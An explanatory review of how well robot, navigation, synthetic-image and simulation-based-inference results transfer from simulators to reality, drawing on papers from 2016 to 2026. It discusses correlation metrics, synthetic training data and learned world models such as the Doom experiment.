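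The most important difference is probably where the simulators' errors were. For both walking robots, the worst errors were in simulating the motors and electronics. These are part of the robot, so a researcher can measure them once and use the result for every task. The remaining contact problem was fairly simple, with four feet pressing on a floor. For a hand, the worst errors come from simulating soft fingertips as they slide and roll over an object, and these errors change with each new object. Aljalbout and colleagues identify contact as especially difficult to simulate when robots handle objects. Real materials deform and friction depends on speed, while simulators often treat a contact as a single point.

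A walking robot can also work with less information than a robot hand. Minitaur trotted using only measurements of its own tilt, and neither it nor ANYmal needed to see the ground on a flat floor. Controlling a hand requires the exact position and orientation of the object, which the fingers often hide. When cameras were used to read the cube's faces, OpenAI's hand had two thirds fewer successes on the half scramble.

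Mistakes also matter less in walking. A robot that puts a foot slightly wrong can usually correct itself with the next step, but a hand that lets go of a cube has failed. The walking test measured average speed, which hardly changes after one bad step, while the hand's test counted successes in a row, a count that ends with the first failure. The figures of 5% for ANYmal and 50 to 13 for the hand therefore exaggerate a real difference between the two robots.

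### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Aljalbout and colleagues describe transfer from simulation as very successful but still facing serious problems. Four-legged robots trained this way can walk over difficult terrain, as can two-legged robots more recently. Drones have beaten human champions in races. Simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips have made much of this possible.

The methods mostly extend those of 2018 and 2019. One humanoid project trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, giving it information that a real robot would not have. It then trained a "student" policy, which received only ordinary sensor readings, to imitate the teacher and earn rewards. Other groups have generalized Hwangbo's idea by training networks to correct simulator errors, such as those in the air forces on a fast drone or the bending of a soft robot arm. Work on motor models also continues,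 as in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), which is about making four-legged robots run faster.

Robots have also improved at handling objects, and the survey lists successful transfers in rearranging objects on a table and assembling parts. But researchers usually score each task differently, so it is difficult to compare these results with each other or with OpenAI's.

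Turning a cube in a robot hand is still a standard research problem. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses typical human hand postures to guide a simulated hand's early attempts, and trains with OpenAI's method of automatically widening the randomization ranges. After 2 billion simulated steps, its best policies averaged 12.3 targets in a row. This appears to be a score in simulation, with a different hand and different settings from OpenAI's, so it doesn't show whether real hands have improved. Even in simulation, the task is still hard enough that some training methods do measurably better than others.

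According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the remaining parts of the reality gap include contact, materials that bend or stretch, and realistic camera images. Other parts are less visible. Manufacturers often restrict access to the software that turns a robot's commands into motor currents, so outsiders cannot simulate it exactly. Parts wear out and heat up, and engineers add safety limits to the real robot that the policy never encountered in training. The survey recommends modeling what matters for the task, reducing the known errors, training the policy to tolerate the rest, testing it on the real robot, and then adjusting the simulator and training again.

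Many groups now also mix simulated data with recordings from real robots, which has improved policies that handle objects using cameras. Real recordings are scarce, so simulation could still supply most of the data. Aljalbout and colleagues leave open whether it can, because making a simulator accurate enough to be useful may take so much work for each task that it limits how much data simulation can produce.

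## Simulated houses: when a better score did not mean a better robot

Indoor navigation researchers came to use simulators to compare methods as well as for training, often without testing on a real robot. Software builds a virtual copy of a real building from a 3D camera scan. A simulated robot, usually called an agent, starts somewhere inside with no map. In the *PointGoal* task, it has to reach a spot given as a distance and direction. In the *ObjectGoal* task, it has to find any object of a named kind, such as a bed.

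The 2019 public competition for Habitat, one of the most widely used simulators of this kind, ran entirely in simulation. By then the best agents could navigate to points in unfamiliar virtual homes almost perfectly. Researchers usually report both the success rate and a score called SPL (success weighted by path length), which gives less credit for a roundabout route. An agent scores 0.5 for a run if it reaches the goal by a path twice as long as the shortest one, and 0 if it fails.

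### One room and its copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether such comparisons would hold on a real robot. They arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout in about ten minutes. Then they ran nine policies on the same routes in the real room and in its simulated copy. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 runs in each setting. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

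The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. It could drive forward 25 cm, turn by 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. Each policy had trained for 500 million steps in Habitat, using scans of other buildings. Some used colour images, some used a depth sensor, and some estimated depth from colour.

The group judged the simulator by how well its scores tracked the real ones. If policy i scores s_i in the simulator and r_i on the robot, their *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between the two:

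SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. A value of 1 means that real scores rise exactly linearly with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores do not help predict real ones. A simulator that scores every policy 20 points too high has a large performance gap but a perfect correlation, so it is still fine for choosing between policies. If the correlation is low, a researcher has to test every change on the robot, even if the policies generally do well there.

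With settings close to the competition's, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in the virtual room, but their real success rates varied widely. For SPL, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

### Sliding along walls

Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, whereas a real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Several other navigation simulators also allowed sliding, as video games often do to make characters easier to steer.

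Habitat's scoring made this worse because it measured each step as a straight line between the agent's starting and ending positions. When an agent slid around an obstacle, that line could pass through the obstacle, so the agent got credit for a shorter path than any real robot could drive. Training reinforced the sliding, much as evolution had reinforced the twitching of Sims's swimmers.

Sliding also hid real differences between policies. With sliding on, three of the nine had almost the same SPL in the virtual room, at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80. On the robot they scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44, the same order as on the robot.

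The three policies trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot, near the middle of the policies tested, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies with this habit fail disastrously in the real world. The test room contained only large boxes and may have been too simple to expose the problem. In scans of furnished buildings, switching sliding off lowered the SPL of those three policies by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the six trained without it.

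To improve the simulator, the group tested it with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of swapped pairs fell from nine to five. These figures probably overstate the simulator's accuracy somewhat, because the group chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Turning off sliding is easy to justify anyway, since the real robot doesn't slide. It is stranger that the simulator did best without random error, because real robots move imprecisely. The researchers suspected that their noise model, which came from another group's earlier measurements, didn't match real conditions.

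### Six real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, took the ObjectGoal task into six homes that their robot had never seen. It had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed, and stop within a metre of it. They compared three kinds of system over 60 searches each:

- An *end-to-end* system, in which a neural network turned camera and depth images directly into movements. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in Habitat.
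- A *modular* system, which drew a map from above and labelled the objects on it. A learned policy chose where on the map to look next, and an ordinary route planner did the driving.
- A *classical* system, which used the same map and planner but always went to the nearest unexplored area.

In simulation, all three systems succeeded about 80% of the time. In the real homes, the modular system's success rate was 90%, up from 81% in simulation, and the classical system's was 80%, up from 78%. The end-to-end system's rate fell from 77% to 23%.

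The last comparison needs a correction, because the two figures belong to different versions of the system. Before the main test, the group had tried four versions in one home and in a scanned copy of it, with ten searches each:

| Version of the end-to-end system | Simulated benchmark | Copy of the home | Real home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Camera settings from the benchmark | 77% | 80% | 0% |
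| 2. Camera settings from the robot | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3. As 2, with object recognition learned from real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 4. As 3, without the final stage of reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |

Version 1 scored the 77% in simulation, and version 4 scored the 23% in the six homes. Version 4 lost about half its score between simulation and the homes, not two thirds. But version 1 would probably have scored even lower than 23% in the homes, since it failed all ten of its real searches.

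The order of the four versions is more worrying. A team choosing by simulated score would have picked version 1, which failed all ten of its searches in the real home. With only ten searches per version, the difference between zero and three successes could easily be chance, so the ranking is uncertain. But the drop for versions 1 and 2, from at least 70% in simulation to zero in the real home, is much too large to be chance.

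Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images. In their tests, an object recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure with simulated images but 0.10 with real ones. The modular system's exploration policy received a map of labelled objects instead of images, and such a map looks much the same whether the home is real or virtual. Randomly varying the images during training, as OpenAI had done for its robot hand, was still an open problem for whole houses.

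The modular system did better in real homes than in simulation, and it failed for different reasons. In simulation it failed in 18.6% of searches, mostly because of flaws in the scans of the houses. More than half of those failures happened because blurry scans made objects hard to recognise, and most of the rest because faulty scans left passages too narrow for the planner. In the real homes it failed six times, and five of those failures happened because the depth sensor misread mirrors and television screens or registered a doorway as blocked. The simulated depth sensor made no errors. Improving object recognition, the most common cause of failure in simulation, would have prevented none of the real failures.

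Camera-based policies can transfer better than this. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025), Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues took an image-processing network pretrained on varied pictures and trained the rest of the policy in simulation. On a wheeled robot, its success rate was 31 percentage points higher than that of the same design trained on real data. *RVN-Bench* (2026) also found simulated data more useful than real data for indoor navigation, though it had 828 hours of simulated data and only 54 hours of real data. Training on the simulated data alone gave a 60% success rate on a real robot, and training on both gave 75%.

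*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition in which 61 teams programmed a robot to find an object and move it somewhere else. The organisers ranked the teams in Habitat, then tested the top three on a real robot in a real apartment. The winner had a success rate of 10.8% in simulation and completed one of its three real runs, while the other two teams completed none. The organisers took this as a sign that simulation had predicted the real results. However, their own reinforcement-learning baseline, which had scored 0% in simulation, completed two of its three real runs. Three runs each are too few to show whether simulation predicted real performance.

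### A cruder simulator that worked better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tried making a simulator less realistic, although the obvious response to these failures is to make simulators more realistic. They trained policies to steer four-legged robots to a given point. Once a second, the policy used a depth image to set the robot's speed and direction.

In the detailed version of the simulator, a walking controller converted that choice into forces at the leg joints 240 times a second, and a physics engine calculated how the robot moved. In the crude version, the robot had no working legs. The program teleported it to where the chosen speed would have taken it, or left it in place if it would have hit something.

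The group then tested the policies on Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby. They trained three policies of each kind and ran each one on five routes, which averaged 10 metres:

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Average commands per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed physics, in Habitat | 60% | 40% | 107.9 |
| Detailed physics, in iGibson (another simulator) | 20% | 67.7% | 76.8 |
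| Teleporting, in Habitat | 93.3% | 100% | 26.4 |

(The 67.7% is presumably a mistake for 66.7%, or ten successes in 15 runs.) The policies trained with detailed physics tended to move slowly and get stuck near obstacles.

One reason for the difference is speed. In a comparison on another simulated robot, three days of teleporting gave a policy about 500 million steps of practice, while seven days of detailed physics gave only 50 million. The other is that policies adapted to the quirks of the simulated legs. One set trained with detailed physics in Habitat succeeded 49.8% of the time there, but only 22.3% of the time with the detailed physics in iGibson.

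The trials on Spot can't separate these two causes, because the group did not test a teleporting policy trained for only 50 million steps. Boston Dynamics also keeps Spot's walking controller secret, so the detailed simulator had to use a different one. The experiment therefore compared a simulator that left the legs out with one that got them partly wrong. An accurate simulation of Spot's legs might have done no harm, apart from being slow.

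Truong and colleagues say their result applies only to robots that already walk reliably, and to tasks that a policy can carry out through simple commands such as "forward at half a metre per second". They write that detailed simulators are still essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers. This fits the experience with ANYmal, which couldn't take a step until its simulator had a good model of its motors.

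Some added detail still helped. The group used 6,000 samples to measure how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed, then added random errors of that size to the teleporting. The policies still succeeded every time, and their SPL on the real robot rose from about 83% to 89%. But when Gervet's group trained with Habitat's built-in model of depth-sensor noise, their robot did worse. Detail seems to be worth adding if someone has measured it on the robot being used.

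### Do simulated rankings hold now?

By 2026 many groups were reporting correlations between simulated and real scores, and the results varied widely. In *EmbodiedSplat*, a navigation study, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a phone to scan the place where the robot would work, then trained further in the simulated copy. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, and real success rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than without the extra training.

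Most of the recent work is about robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine models in simulation and in reality and found a much weaker correlation between the rankings, from 0.18 to 0.58 depending on the measure. The models' performance dropped most from simulation to reality on tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes and hanging up mugs.

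How well simulated results match real ones also depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested the same five models on three simulated benchmarks and in 1,115 real runs. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. Training the models briefly in the best of the three simulators raised its correlation to 0.875, apparently because the models adapted to its visual appearance. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the models began to fit the simulator too closely, and the changes that hurt their performance in simulation no longer matched those that hurt it in reality.

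High correlations between simulated and real results can be weak evidence that a simulator ranks policies well. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, with the policies in the right order both times, but it compared only three policies. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking against real-world results with three policies on a single task. High correlations are also easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly in quality, but researchers usually need help comparing policies of similar quality.

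*SO-101 Bench* (2026) illustrates why a simulator may misrank policies with similar scores. Every policy did better in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One model put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock away. The benchmark's developers conclude that comparisons between policies still hold on the real arm. That may be true of the policies they tested, but the simulator's error varied by up to 22 points between policies, so two policies 10 points apart in simulation could easily rank in the opposite order on the real arm.

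Researchers can run a few real trials alongside the simulated ones to check how well the results match. SureSim, a method described in the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), uses these pairs to work out how far to trust a large number of simulated runs, then estimates a range for the real success rate. The simulated runs narrow that range when the paired results agree well, but in a test where they agreed poorly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than the real trials alone.

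## Predictors trained on simulated pictures and simulated experiments

The object recogniser that did much worse on real images in Gervet's tests only made predictions. Such a system's answers don't affect which image it sees next, so it can't find a bug in the simulator by trial and error, as Sims's swimmers did.

A network trained on simulated images can come to rely on things that are true only in the simulator. In training, the network receives an image with the right label, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make that label more probable, so the network can learn to use any feature that goes along with the label. Suppose a game's artists used one asphalt texture for every road. A network can learn that this texture means "road" and be right every time in the game, but real asphalt doesn't have that texture. Testing the network on more images from the game won't reveal the problem,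 because the roads in them all have the same texture.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes an experiment that separated the effects of such artifacts from those of other differences. The researchers added the artifacts of an image generator, a neural network that produces pictures, to real training images. Even the weakest artifacts made the images less useful for training. But real images with fairly strong artifacts were still more useful than fully generated ones, so the content of the pictures mattered too. The generated aircraft, for example, looked broadly like aircraft but lacked details needed to tell one type from another.

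### Street scenes from a video game

A self-driving car's vision system has to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. To train one, people normally outline every object by hand, which takes 60 to 90 minutes per image. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) instead took images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and labelled 24,966 in 49 hours. They estimated the usual method would have taken at least 12 person-years.

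The researchers had no access to the game's code, so they intercepted the instructions it sent to the graphics card. A game draws a surface by combining a shape, a texture and a small program that computes how the surface looks. Pixels that share all three almost always belong to the same type of object. Once someone had clicked on a patch of pavement to label it, the software could apply that label wherever the same combination appeared in other images.

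The group tested its networks on real street images from a collection called CamVid. The score for each class is the *intersection over union*:

IoU = pixels correctly labelled "road" / pixels that are road, or that the network labelled "road", or both

A perfect score is 100%. These are the averages over 11 classes:

| Training images | Average IoU |
| --- | --- |
| Game images only | 43.6 |
| All 367 real images | 65.0 |
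| Game images and a quarter of the real ones | 63.9 |
| Game images and a third of the real ones | 65.2 |
| Game images and half of the real ones | 66.5 |
| Game images and all the real ones | 68.9 |

Training on nearly 25,000 game images alone gave much worse results than training on 367 photographs. The comparison slightly favours the photographs, because they came from the same collection as the test images. A model trained on photographs of a different city would probably also have scored below 65.0. The game images were clearly useful when added to photographs, since they replaced about two thirds of the hand labelling without reducing accuracy.

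The game images later became a common test for methods of adapting models from simulated to real streets. The survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) names three methods that do well with them: MIC, HRDA and SePiCo. These also train on unlabeled photographs of real streets.

### When simulated pictures lowered accuracy

Richter and colleagues repeated the experiment on KITTI, a smaller collection with 100 training images and 46 test images. Adding the game images raised the average from 59.0 to 61.6, but some classes got worse:

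| Class | Real images only | Real and game images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| Car | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Sign | 43.2 | 40.5 |
| Fence | 46.0 | 42.8 |
| Bicyclist | 27.9 | 22.6 |

The entire gain came from the pedestrian class. The average score across the other ten classes fell by about 0.1 points. The network trained only on real images almost never labelled a pedestrian correctly, presumably because 100 images contained too few pedestrians, while the game supplied many.

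Richter and colleagues don't explain the losses. The game's cyclists and fences may have looked unrealistic, or the network may have begun to label some cyclists as pedestrians. The test set had only 46 images, so a difference of a few points could also be chance. On CamVid, their network beat an earlier system with the same basic design in all 11 classes, including cyclists and fences, so the game's versions of these objects did not hurt performance everywhere.

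The order of training seems to matter. *Is Synthetic Image Useful for Transfer Learning?* (2024) took a network that had already learned from a large collection of photographs and trained it further for a new task. Mixing synthetic images with the real ones often made the network less accurate than using the real ones alone. When it trained on the synthetic images in a separate stage before the real ones, it learned from the real images faster on all ten datasets. Richter's group had also finished by training on real images only, which probably helped the network unlearn some of the game's peculiarities but didn't prevent the losses on KITTI.

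Adding more synthetic images of the same kind helps only up to a point. In *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022), accuracy on real images peaked at 20,000 synthetic training images. Starting with a network already trained on photographs helped more than randomly altering the synthetic images, because that network could already detect the edges and textures of real images.

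### When they helped

Simulated images can be more useful than extra real ones. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) is about estimating the direction a vehicle faces in a photograph. Adding rendered vehicles to a set of real photographs reduced the error more than adding a second set of real photographs did.

The paper gives two reasons. The first is that small photo collections lacked some viewing angles, whereas a renderer can show a car from any angle. The second is that rendered images have different statistics from photographs, so a network that has to handle both must rely on features they share. This is the same idea as domain randomization, and it suggests why rendered images that are useless alone can still help when added to photographs.

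Several groups got better results by adding a real camera's flaws to their rendered images, which are otherwise unnaturally clean, with no dust, blur or distortion. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (2018) added one camera's lens distortion and blur to the image pairs used to train networks to judge depth. On real images from that camera, the depth maps were much more detailed, especially near the edges, where the blur was strongest. *DepthSynth* (2017) found that simulating a depth sensor's noise also worked better than clean rendering, and that further training on 200 real scans then added little.

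Learned shading can make a simulated image more useful for training than physically accurate lighting does. Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data*, trained neural networks to add shading to simple computer-drawn scenes. The resulting images were almost as good for training as real ones, and better than images from a renderer that fully simulated how light bounces around a room.

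### Working back from a measurement

Scientists use simulators to learn about things they cannot measure directly. For example, an epidemic simulator takes an infection rate and a recovery rate and computes the number of new cases each day. Health officials know the daily cases and want to infer the rates. Many combinations of rates could have produced roughly the same cases, so the best answer is a probability distribution over the rates. Statisticians call this distribution the *posterior*, and for most simulators nobody can calculate it exactly.

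In *simulation-based inference*, a neural network can learn to estimate it in three steps:

1. Draw the parameters θ (here the two rates) at random from a range that seems plausible beforehand, called the *prior*.
2. Run the simulator with those parameters and record the output x.
3. Repeat this many times, then train a network that takes x and returns a probability distribution q(θ | x).

Training minimizes

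loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulated runs. The loss is low if the network gives a high probability to the parameters that actually produced each output. The researcher can then enter the real measurements and get an estimate almost at once.

The loss is computed only on the simulator's outputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the network's answers on any other data. This matters if no setting of the simulator's parameters can produce data like the real data, a problem called *misspecification*. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review, gives the example of health offices that report some weekend infections on the following Monday. The simulator doesn't model this weekend delay, so it never produces the weekly dip and jump in reported infections, whatever rates it uses.

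Older methods also give wrong answers when the simulator is wrong, but their errors are easier to interpret. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), standard sampling methods eventually settle on the parameters that bring the simulator as close as possible to the real data, whereas a neural network's estimate may simply be inaccurate.

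### Confidently wrong answers

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) demonstrated this with a simple simulator. It draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown centre θ and a standard deviation of 1, then reports their average and standard deviation. Only the average is needed to estimate θ, and it is usually within about 0.1 of θ.

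The group then made up "real" data with additional noise. At the higher of two noise levels, the reported standard deviation was about 2.2 instead of 1. It typically varies by only 0.07 in the simulator, so 2.2 is about 17 times the usual variation away from 1 and far outside the training data. The correct calculation does not use the standard deviation. The networks had learned to handle values near 1, but their training did not determine what they would do with 2.2.

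The researchers tried three neural methods, including the one described above. All were accurate when the data matched the simulator, and all were badly wrong at the higher noise level. Two of them gave ranges for θ that did not overlap. Retraining with a different random starting point always gave a similar loss of accuracy, but the error was unpredictable, so subtracting a fixed amount could not correct it.

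They then ran a larger test with three simulators, four increasing levels of mismatch and 50 datasets at each level. They could compute the correct posterior for these simulators by other means, so they checked how much of it lay inside the range that a network gave for θ. A network's 90% range should contain 90% of the correct posterior, and if it contains less, the network is overconfident. As the mismatch grew, the networks generally became more overconfident and more erratic. Their ranges often missed the correct posterior altogether.

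Cannon and colleagues call their changes to the data relatively innocuous. That seems fair for a task about financial markets, in which they imitated a burst of volatility by multiplying 16 of 100 values by five or more, but less fair for another task, in which the added noise was over ten times the largest spread the simulator could produce. Even a good method shouldn't be expected to produce a good estimate from data like that, but it would at least give a wide range.

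An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, came closer to doing so. It ran the simulator 100,000 times and kept the 1% of runs whose output was most similar to the real data, so its answer consisted of parameters that had produced something at least roughly similar. In two of the three tasks it stayed cautious, or nearly so, at every level of mismatch, but it did poorly on the financial task. Averaging several separately trained networks also helped in most cases but did not prevent failure.

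### Tests and remedies

Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether the real data resemble anything the simulator produces. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) describes a test that compares the network's internal summaries of real and simulated data and flags a mismatch if they differ too much. Where a slower standard sampler is available, researchers can also compare its answer with the network's. In tests, the two answers were nearly identical when the simulator was right and differed considerably when it was wrong.

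Repairing the estimate is harder. A simple remedy is to add random noise to the simulated data during training. *MA-SBI* (2026) reports that this recovered 99% of the lost accuracy on a task with a small mismatch, but only 20% on a task where the mismatch was larger than the added noise allowed for.

A more elaborate remedy uses real measurements whose true parameters are unknown. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, trained one network to make simulated data look real and another to make real data look simulated. They passed simulated data through both networks and required that the original parameters could still be estimated afterwards, so that the conversion would not destroy useful information. They convert a new real measurement with the second network before estimating its parameters.

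They tested this on two artificial problems and two pieces of laboratory equipment, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, the task is to estimate how far a hatch is open, from 0 to 45 degrees. In the light tunnel, it is to estimate the brightness of three coloured lights, each from 0 to 255, and the setting of a filter. Researchers can set these values themselves, so they can check the estimates. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* that both tunnels' simulators leave out sensor noise, and that the wind tunnel's also simplifies the airflow.

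| Task | Error, plain network | Error, with remedy | Overconfidence, plain network | Overconfidence, with remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic with weekend delays | 0.059 | 0.059 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pendulum with unmodelled friction | 0.774 | 0.287 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.77 | 4.10 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Light tunnel | 66.2 | 35.3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The remedy roughly halved the error on the real equipment. Without it, the light-tunnel estimates were about as bad as always guessing the middle of the brightness range would be if all levels were equally likely. The weekend delays were a mild problem, so there was little to repair.

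The overconfidence score is the gap between how often the network's ranges should contain the true value and how often they do, averaged over all confidence levels from 0 to 100%. Perfectly calibrated ranges would contain the true value 50% of the time on average and score zero. In the wind tunnel, the plain network's ranges contained the true hatch angle only about 8% of the time on average. The remedy raised this to 22%, so the network was more accurate but still far too confident.

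Remedies of this kind can also make things worse. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recover handwritten digits from blurred pictures. Some of the networks also learned to make their internal summaries of real and simulated data look alike. When 10% of the pixels were turned black or white at random, however, the best of these networks had an error of 0.207, compared with 0.326 for the plain network. Training with added noise gave a lower error of 0.176.

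The group then kept the camera unchanged and used digits from a different collection, with narrower margins. This time the prior was wrong, because the networks had trained on digits with a different shape. The plain network's error was 0.252, and every remedy raised it to between 0.31 and 0.39.

Making the summaries look alike teaches a network to ignore whatever distinguishes real data from simulated data. This helps if the difference is dirt on the picture but hurts if it is evidence about the answer, and a researcher with real data may not know which it is. In another test by Elsemüller and colleagues, one remedy failed badly on the "real" data while still doing well on simulated data. They therefore recommend checking both whether a remedy makes the summaries more alike and whether it improves the fit to the real data.

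Networks learn more reliably from real measurements when the correct answers are known. Senouf and colleagues tested sets of 10 to 1,000 such measurements and found that even a small set was important. A method that used only real data without answers failed completely when the mismatch between simulation and reality was large. Jang and colleagues later got better results without known answers, but did not compare their method directly with methods that use them.

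Senouf's group also tried to use a patient's blood pressure to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. Measuring this directly involves injecting cold fluid and tracking the temperature downstream. They had such measurements from 350 patients, along with a simulator of blood flow. Given 200 measurements with known answers, their method beat all the alternatives they tried, but was still slightly overconfident.

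Having few known answers can be a serious constraint. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2025) reported that a method called RoPE gave reliable estimates from a small set. *MA-SBI* rebuilt RoPE from its published description and found that it did badly with few examples on one task. *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* points out that some fields, such as cosmology and neuroscience, may have no known answers at all. Researchers there have to rely on the simulator because they cannot measure the parameters directly.

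## Policies trained inside learned world models, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, several groups have trained policies inside world models, which are simulators that a neural network learns from recordings. A policy can find a simulator's errors by trial and error, unlike a network that only makes predictions.

### How a policy practises in a learned model

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Let some policy act in the target, and record each state s, action a, next state s′ and reward.
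2. Train a network to predict s′ from s and a, by adjusting it to maximize Σ log p(s′ | s, a) over the recordings.
3. Start from a recorded state and let a new policy choose an action. Draw the next state from the network's prediction, treat it as the current state, and continue.
4. Adjust the new policy so that it earns more reward in these runs.

Researchers call a run of this kind an *imagined rollout*. Nothing corrects the network during a rollout, so an error in one prediction becomes part of the input for the next. In step 2 the network learns to be accurate in the recorded situations, but in step 4 the policy moves towards whatever situations have the highest predicted reward, whether or not the recordings include them.

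A world model doesn't have to produce pictures. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which searched ahead in a learned model without reconstructing the board or screen, and mastered Go, chess and shogi this way. In most work on robots, the model does predict camera images, because the policy needs them as input.

### A Doom level inside a neural network

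In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber tested whether a policy could learn a level of the video game *Doom* without playing it. In the level, monsters across the room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the average score over 100 games in a row is above 750.

Their system had three parts:

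- A vision network, with 4.4 million adjustable numbers, compressed each frame of the game into a code of 64 numbers.
- A memory network, with 1.7 million, took the current code, the player's action and its own record of earlier frames. It predicted the next code and whether the player would die.
- A controller, with only 1,088, computed the action as a weighted sum of the current code and the memory network's internal state.

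The first two parts learned from 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. An evolutionary algorithm then trained controllers entirely within the game predicted by the memory network. The predicted game had walls that stopped the player, several fireballs in flight at once, and player deaths, but it sometimes had the wrong number of monsters.

In early experiments, a controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. No movement does this in the actual game, so a policy that relies on it fails there. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the whole internal state of the simulator's memory network, much as if a player could read the game's memory while playing, and that this made it easier to find movements that led to harmless predictions.

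To prevent this, they made the model less predictable. The memory network gives a probability to each of several possible outcomes, and a setting called the *temperature*, τ, changes how often the program picks the unlikely ones. In the usual scheme, an outcome with probability p is picked with a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). If a monster has a 10% chance of starting to fire at a temperature of 1, that chance falls to about 1% at 0.5 and to less than one in a billion at 0.1. At 1.15 it rises to about 13%.

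*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, gives the average scores of controllers that practised at five temperatures. The number after ± is the spread between single games:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
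| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but survived less than six seconds in the game, slightly worse than random movement. The monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no chance to practise dodging. This differs slightly from the failure with the vanishing fireballs, because here the controller had nothing to exploit. It resembles the failure of the heating policy trained only on mild winters.

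At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game. Fireballs moved erratically, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that survived for 918 steps in the model lasted 1,092 steps (about 31 seconds) in the game and easily solved the level. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less, though it played more consistently.

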